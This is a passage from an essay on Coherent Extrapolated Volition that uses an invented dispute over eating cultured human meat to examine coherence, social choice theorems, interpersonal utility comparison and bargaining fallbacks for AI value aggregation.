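Yudkowsky also says that the AI needs less agreement to avoid a narrow range of possible futures than to steer humankind into one. The futures in which nobody ever eats the meat are probably a narrow range. If 1,000 towns each had an independent 1% chance of starting to eat it, the chance that none of them would is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An AI enforcing a worldwide ban would therefore be steering humankind into a very small share of its possible futures, which requires a lot of agreement.

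The cheesecake example points the other way, since there too the AI would stop people from doing something. But Yudkowsky would listen to distant future selves because they can warn people about things they will regret, and an idealized Tom wouldn't regret eating the meat. Nora's objection also comes from a short distance, not from an incomprehensible future self. At that distance, Tom's wishes lose little weight from being hard to explain, so Nora gains little from the difference in how distance affects "yes" and "no".

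The asymmetry would help Nora more if people asked the AI to promote the meat, for instance by making it a cheap staple food. That would need a strong "yes", and her objection might well prevent it. The asymmetry helps her much less in stopping Tom from buying the meat from someone else.

### The rules Yudkowsky demoted

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days of writing them. He left them in the document but reclassified the rules on coherence and influence (what the AI does in pursuit of coherent goals) as features of a "Nice Place to Live", a society that people might choose under CEV. The first version of CEV is instead meant to find out what procedure people want to replace it with.

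He worried that rules requiring compromise would be hard to remove, because people would have to compromise even on how to remove them. He now wanted a strong enough win to allow the whole procedure to be rewritten. The first version might still include the old rules, but only if they didn't prevent such a rewrite.

Nora therefore can't count on objections having extra weight, and Tom can't rely on the two-to-one rule or anything like it to protect him from a large majority that wants a ban. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people formed one coherent group and the other 20% formed another, the 80% might vote to exclude the 20%. For someone like Tom, coherence among people who feel disgust easily could be much worse than a lack of coherence. But Yudkowsky's later comment reaffirms the principle that the AI should act only where volitions cohere, which doesn't depend on the demoted details.

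The change also means that Nora and Tom may first need to agree on a procedure, which they could do without agreeing about the meat. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept that experiments should settle it. The comparison is imperfect because an experiment can show that one scientist is wrong, whereas Nora and Tom may both have the facts right. They might still find it easier to agree on a procedure before knowing which of them it would favour.

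Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might not have to settle the disagreement over meat. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to give civilization emergency help, not decide its future. He also imagines a Nice Place to Live, with a small set of universal background rules that don't govern the details of individual lives. Nora and Tom could agree on an AI that prevents disasters even if they never agreed on what it should do about meat.

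### Whether premise 4 is true

Lasting differences in values can prevent coherence on a question only if they include preferences about others' conduct and each side is large enough, and cares enough, to keep the other from prevailing. Evidence about disgust sensitivity doesn't show how often this would happen after idealization, because it doesn't measure how much people would then care about each other's behaviour.

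Nora's score of 5 on the pathogen items is about one standard deviation above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about 17% of people score at least as high. Suppose half of them would still want a ban after idealization and everyone else would side with Tom. Nora's side would then be 8.5% of the population, though the assumption of half is a guess. Under the two-to-one rule, they would prevent a coherent guarantee of Tom's freedom if they cared, on average, at least 5.4 times as much as everyone else. They would have to care more than 21 times as much to get a coherent ban.

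A ratio of 5.4 isn't absurd, since many people might hardly care whether anyone can eat such meat. So Premise 4 could be true of this case, and it is probably true of some practice. But it is false as a general claim about differences in disgust, because most of those differences concern what people do themselves or would be too weak to block agreement.

Even where premise 4 is true, CEV still gives the AI an instruction, which is to leave the matter alone. Nora can object that this instruction favours Tom and that someone had to choose it over a majority vote or a compromise. Premise 5 is about whether that choice is arbitrary.

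## Whether the remaining disagreement can be aggregated

Premise 5 of the argument is that where coherence fails, any rule for settling the choice is arbitrary. Arbital lists a similar objection among people's common first reactions to the question of what a superintelligence should do. The objection is that different people want different things, so whoever picks a way of combining their wishes is really deciding the outcome.

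### Three rules and three answers

Suppose there are three possible policies on the meat. Under A, companies may sell it anywhere. Under B, they may sell it only in separate places, which people like Nora can avoid. Under C, nobody may make it. After idealization, 60% of people are like Tom and 40% are like Nora, and each kind values the policies as follows. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Tom's value | Nora's value | Share who put it first | Average of rescaled values | Average of raw values |
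|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: allowed anywhere | 10 | 0 | 60% | .60 | 6 |
| B: allowed in separate places | 9 | 4 | 0% | .62 | 7 |
| C: banned | 0 | 20 | 40% | .40 | 8 |

A majority vote picks A. Rescaling each person's values to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best picks B. Tom's values for A, B and C become 1, .9 and 0, Nora's become 0, .2 and 1, and B has the highest average, .6 × .9 + .4 × .2 = .62. Adding up the raw values picks C, which averages .4 × 20 = 8.

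Majority vote treats everyone alike, but it ignores that Tom would hardly mind B. Rescaling accounts for that while giving everyone the same range. Adding raw values counts people's feelings at full strength, so a minority with strong feelings can win.

The theory of collective choice doesn't establish which rule is right. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet four modest conditions: it must produce a consistent ranking whatever people prefer, follow unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and make nobody a dictator. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers things doesn't avoid this result if we can't compare those strengths between people.

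The top-rated comment on a LessWrong post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), suggests that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all choose consistently between gambles, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. A utility is a number for how much a person prefers something. The theorem supports adding people's utilities, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person's should get.

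### What one of Nora's points is worth

In the example, those weights determine which option wins. If one of Nora's points is worth *k* of Tom's, A scores 6, B scores 5.4 + 1.6*k* and C scores 8*k*. A wins if *k* is below .375, C wins if it is above about .84, and B wins in between.

Nora's values cover twice the range of Tom's. She may have more at stake, or she may react more strongly to most things, so that a 20 from her is no more serious than a 10 from him. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

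We can't tell from people's choices which explanation is right. Given her values, Nora would be equally happy with B and with a gamble offering a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A, since 0.2 × 20 = 4. If we multiplied all her values by ten, she would still accept the same gambles. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, explain that each person's unit of utility is therefore arbitrary. Preferences alone don't give meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka does to Bob.

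The worry is old. Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, as writing that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" as add one man's happiness to another's. Binmore thinks there are at least as many views on how to compare people's welfare as there are authors on the subject.

One approach is to pick some statistical feature of people's values and make it equal for everyone. The choice of feature fixes *k*:

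| Feature made equal | Value of *k* | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw values) | 1.00 | C |
| Distance from the worst policy to the average | .79 | B |
| Standard deviation | .52 | B |
| Distance from the worst policy to the best | .50 | B |
| Distance from the average to the best policy | .31 | A |

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour equalizing the variance (equivalently, the standard deviation) because they think it best gives everyone an equal say. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with them on the problem, says the work in a sense failed because no method clearly stood out. B wins in three of the five rows, but that is weak evidence for B, since we could easily add more rows.

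Rescaling can also depend on policies that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes policy D, under which public canteens serve only this meat. D is nobody's favourite, since Tom values it at 5 and Nora at −20. Adding D extends Nora's scale to run from −20 to 20, so A, B and C now count as .5, .6 and 1 for her. A's average rises to .80 and B's to .78, so A now beats B.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, avoids this by using a person's whole range of preferences, from the worst thing they have conceived of to the best. He argues that if welfare is just getting what one prefers, scaling this range from 0 to 1 is the only correct method. Two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied, and two people at the top must be equally well off.

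But this method has the odd consequence that people who are good at imagining misery count as better off, because their actual situation is further from the worst they can imagine. If Nora could imagine many things far more revolting than this meat, the meat would take up less of her scale and her objection would count for less. Hausman concludes that we should stop equating welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, which is a problem for anyone who wants CEV to add up preferences.

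An AI that understood people's brains could answer part of the question. We earlier supposed that Nora was three times as sensitive to disgust as Tom. If the AI found that she reacted three times as strongly to everything, it could divide her values by three. Then *k* would be .33 and A would win. If she reacted more strongly only to the meat, the AI might leave her values alone, and C would win. Landy and Piazza's view that some people generally have stronger feelings and make more extreme judgements would support dividing. But even with these facts, the AI would have to decide whether people who feel everything more strongly have a stronger claim to get their way.

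CEV needs a way to compare the strength of different people's emotions even before premise 5. Yudkowsky's measure of coherence gives more weight to wishes backed by stronger emotions, so without that comparison the AI can't tell whether the Noras' wishes offset the Toms'.

### Bargaining and its starting point

Bargaining seems to avoid the comparison, since each side only has to decide whether an offer is better for itself than the fallback, which is what happens without a deal.

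If the fallback is C, Nora's group already has its favourite policy and will refuse any change. If it is A, Tom's group will refuse for the same reason. If it is B, Tom's group will accept only a move to A and Nora's only a move to C, so they will stay at B. None of the three policies is better for both groups than another, so bargaining over the meat alone leaves the fallback in place.

The right fallback isn't obvious. Suppose nobody has yet made the meat when the AI starts work. The world then resembles C, because nobody is eating the meat, but the law resembles A, because nobody has banned it, so each group could describe its favourite policy as the status quo.

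Bargaining works better when there are several issues to trade. Suppose Tom cares a lot about keeping a forest wild and Nora cares only slightly about building on it. Tom might accept restrictions on the meat in exchange for her support on the forest. Both would be better off by their own standards, and nobody would have to compare their feelings. The terms would still depend on the fallback, because the side that would lose more without a deal has to offer more.

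### Sen's prude and lewd reader

Another approach is to let people make certain choices about their own lives, whatever anyone else wants. Sen's example in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) is whether to sleep on one's back or one's belly, which he thinks society should leave to each person even if most other people care. He proved that even a very small amount of this freedom can conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer.

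Sen illustrates the conflict with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people considered obscene. There are three possibilities:

- *a*: the prude reads it.
- *b*: the lewd reader reads it.
- *c*: nobody reads it.

The prude likes *c* best. If someone must read the book, he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the lewd reader further, so he ranks the outcomes *c*, *a*, *b*. The lewd reader is amused by the thought of the prude having to read it and thinks it would be a waste if nobody read it, so he ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*.

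1. Whether the prude reads the book is his own business. He prefers *c* to *a*, so society should rank *c* above *a*.
2. Whether the lewd reader reads it is his business. He prefers *b* to *c*, so society should rank *b* above *c*.
3. Both men prefer *a* to *b*, so society should rank *a* above *b*.

Society therefore ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*, so whichever option it chooses, it ranks another higher. Sen proved that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, always follow unanimous preferences, and also give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each.

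Sen's theorem doesn't apply directly to A, B and C, because Tom and Nora rank those policies in opposite orders and so have no shared preference that could conflict with individual liberty. A conflict like Sen's also requires both people to care about each other's conduct. If Tom didn't mind what Nora ate, they would have no shared preference that overrode his choice about his own dinner.

The theorem does matter for anyone who wants to add individual rights to CEV. The prude and the lewd reader agree that *a* is better than *b*. To act on that agreement, the AI would have to stop the lewd reader from choosing a book for himself. Protecting his choice would go against a preference both men share, so CEV's designers would have to decide which principle should take priority.

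Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, offer one of several proposed solutions. They would let a person decide only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm to people who had no say in it. But whether Nora's revulsion at Tom's dinner counts as serious harm depends on how we compare her feelings with his, so this proposal brings back the problem of *k*.

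The economist Pedro Schwartz, in an essay for Econlib (2015), prefers property and trade. If the lewd reader owns the only copy, he can sell it to the prude, who can lock it away, and both are happier. Nora could likewise pay people not to make the meat, but she would have to pay everyone who might ever want to, and how much she could offer would depend on her wealth. Giving someone the right would settle the dispute, but it would also decide who pays. If Nora had the right to forbid the meat, Tom would have to pay her instead.

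Letting people describe the situation in their own ways doesn't seem to help. Nora may think of the meat as a use of human bodies, while Tom thinks of it as a kind of food. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem to people who conceive of the same events differently, and found that their rights can still conflict with their unanimous preferences.

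In a passage that Schwartz quotes, Sen writes that individual freedom ultimately depends less on rules than on people developing values that respect each other's personal choices. Growing up farther together might give Nora such values, but then the argument would already have failed at premise 3.

### Ignoring preferences about others' conduct

The AI could instead ignore preferences about others' conduct. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that utilitarians should count a person's preferences about their own goods and opportunities, but not their preferences about other people's. Otherwise, a person would count for more or less than one depending on whether others wish them well or ill.

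Nora's remaining interest would then be in keeping away from the meat. B would serve that interest as well as C, so her values for A, B and C might become 0, 4 and 4. The raw averages would be 6, 7 and 1.6, and the rescaled averages .60, .94 and .40, so B would have the highest average on both measures. A majority vote would still pick A, so the rules would still disagree, but none of them would pick a ban.

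However, the same rule should apply to Tom. He may not want to eat the meat himself, and his wish that other people be free to eat it is also a preference about others. If we ignore that wish, he may have no stake in the matter. The rule would also exclude wishes that most people would want the AI to count, such as a wish that strangers' children have enough to eat.

Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, of antisocial preferences such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. That would protect Tom from someone who wanted him to suffer, but Nora bears him no ill will. She might think he would be better off without the meat. Excluding her wish would require showing that disgust is similar to malice, and many people who share her feelings would reject the comparison.

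### Separate communities and individual volition

B already separates people to some extent. A more complete separation would give each community, or even each person, an AI that followed only their own extrapolated volition. Tom would probably be content with this. Nora would still object to what happened elsewhere, but she might prefer separation to living among people who eat the meat.

Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because people could never switch back to a collective procedure. Starting with one would let today's people decide later even who counts, such as whether to give chimpanzees citizenship.

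He also once wanted to rule out people affecting each other without consent, even in the smallest way. He became unsure because he thinks this would remove much of human nature, including some good parts.

These are reasonable grounds for not starting with separation, but we still need a way to combine people's wishes in the meantime. If the Toms and Noras had to decide collectively whether to separate, the result could again depend on whether they used majority vote, rescaling or raw values.

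### The parliamentary model

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliament" for deciding how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Arbital's account of CEV adapts this to disagreements between people, with delegates for everyone's extrapolated volition. Delegates can use more of their limited influence on the issues they care about most, so they can make the kind of trade that Nora and Tom made over the forest.

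The parliament also needs a fallback if negotiations fail. In Bostrom's version, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, though it never takes place. Each side's chance of winning would equal its share of the votes. The delegates would therefore expect failed negotiations to lead to a *random dictator*, meaning that one randomly chosen vote would decide everything.

In the example, this fallback gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. It is worth .6 × 10 = 6 to Tom and .4 × 20 = 8 to Nora. Nora's delegates would therefore reject B, which she values at 4. Both sides would accept a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C, which is worth 6.3 to Tom and 8.8 to Nora. The parliament could reach a deal like this without comparing Tom's and Nora's utilities, because multiplying all of Nora's values by ten wouldn't change which deals she accepts.

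But the fallback is dangerous, as Cederborg (2023) shows in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Suppose a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. The other delegates must treat the fanatics' small share of the vote as a real chance of that outcome. To eliminate that chance, they will agree to a less extreme but still horrible outcome.

Arbital now includes a note by Yudkowsky with illustrative figures. Suppose fanatics are 1% of the population, and for everyone else the worst outcome is 100 times as bad as the best one is good. Even if everyone else agreed on what they wanted, the random-dictator fallback would be worth .99 × 1 + .01 × (−100) = −.01 to each of them. They would be slightly better off letting the fanatics control everything, as long as the fanatics did them no harm. Yudkowsky accepts that this is more than enough reason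 to reject the fallback.

Cederborg's objection matters for Nora and Tom even though Nora isn't a fanatic and doesn't want Tom to suffer. It shows that a fallback can look fair because it gives everyone an equal chance, and still produce terrible results. Removing the lottery wouldn't make the parliament fair either because, as Cederborg points out, any majority that held together, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

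Cederborg proposes ignoring a preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This keeps some benevolent wishes that Dworkin's rule excludes, such as the wish that strangers' children have enough to eat. Whether it excludes Nora's wish depends on her reasons. If she just finds Tom's dinner revolting, the AI would ignore her wish unless Tom wanted it counted. If she thinks that eating human cells degrades him, she could claim concern for his well-being. Tom would disagree about what is good for him, and someone would have to decide whose idea of well-being the AI should use.

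### Letting extrapolated people choose the rule

Perhaps extrapolated people could choose the rule, so that the programmers don't have to. This is close to what Yudkowsky has in mind for the first version of CEV.

However, the AI needs a rule for combining their opinions about rules. Suppose Nora and Tom know which policy each rule would lead to and care only about that. Tom then values majority vote at 10, rescaling at 9 and adding raw values at 0, while Nora values them at 0, 4 and 20. These are the values they gave to A, B and C, so each rule selects itself. Asking people to choose a rule for choosing the rule would give the same results, as would adding further levels of choice.

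Yudkowsky saw the general problem, writing that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him much as long as people end up somewhere good to live. He also acknowledges that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

Asked whether wiser people should have more influence, he replies that the first version would still need a majority vote of extrapolated volitions to decide how to judge wisdom. His answer shows how hard it is to avoid choosing an aggregation rule. Majority vote may be the natural place to start, but in the example it favours Tom.

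People might agree more easily if they didn't know the results in advance, which is one reason Arbital gives for settling on CEV early. Suppose Nora and Tom choose a policy without knowing which of them they will be. Harsanyi thought they should choose the policy with the highest average utility. The averages are 6, 7 and 8 for A, B and C, so they would choose C. The philosopher John Rawls thought they should make the worst position as good as possible. If we compare the raw values, the worst positions are worth 0, 4 and 0, so they would choose B. Ignorance removes people's reason to favour themselves, but it doesn't settle how cautious they should be or how to compare their utilities.

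People can also care about procedures for other reasons. Nora might think majority vote is fair even when she loses, as many voters do. If enough people like Nora and Tom felt this way, they could agree on a rule while still disagreeing about the meat. The example shows only that asking people again doesn't guarantee an answer.

### Whether premise 5 is true

Disagreement makes a collective choice indeterminate only when reasonable rules give different results. Suppose we hold Nora's and Tom's values fixed and vary only the share of people like each of them. If fewer than 20% are like Nora, majority vote and all five methods in the table of features pick A. If more than about 65% are like her, they all pick C. Their results differ only between those figures.

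We guessed earlier that 8.5% of the population might still want a ban. With that share, all six rules pick A, so the choice among them doesn't affect the outcome, even though the disagreement is permanent. Adding raw values would pick something else only if Nora's values were at least 2.7 times as large, and would pick a ban only if they were about six times as large. Bargaining could still produce a ban if C were the fallback, but we would need a reason to give a small minority that advantage.

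When the rules give different results, premise 5 is largely right. Arrow's and Sen's theorems show that no single rule can have every attractive property, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. None of the proposed solutions gives both Nora and Tom a reason to accept a particular result unless they already agree about how to compare their feelings, which preferences count, or what happens if they make no deal.

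But a rule can be contestable without being as arbitrary as a coin toss. There are good reasons, for example, to avoid the random-dictator fallback and to ignore a sadist's wish for victims. These reasons rule out some procedures, even if several remain.

CEV's own default when wishes don't cohere is to do nothing about the meat, on the grounds that the AI shouldn't impose anything on humankind without clear support. Tom will find this more convincing than Nora will, since inaction favours him. CEV does determine what the AI should do if we accept this default, although Nora and Tom may disagree about the default too if we think it must be justified to everyone.

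Disgust poses no special difficulty for the theory of aggregation. The numbers and theorems would be the same if Nora's objection came from religion or a love of tradition. But disgust sensitivity makes the problem of comparing utilities unusually easy to see, because it is partly a difference in how strongly people react. Nora's sensitivity leads her to object, but it is also a reason to doubt that her 20 represents twice as much as Tom's 10.
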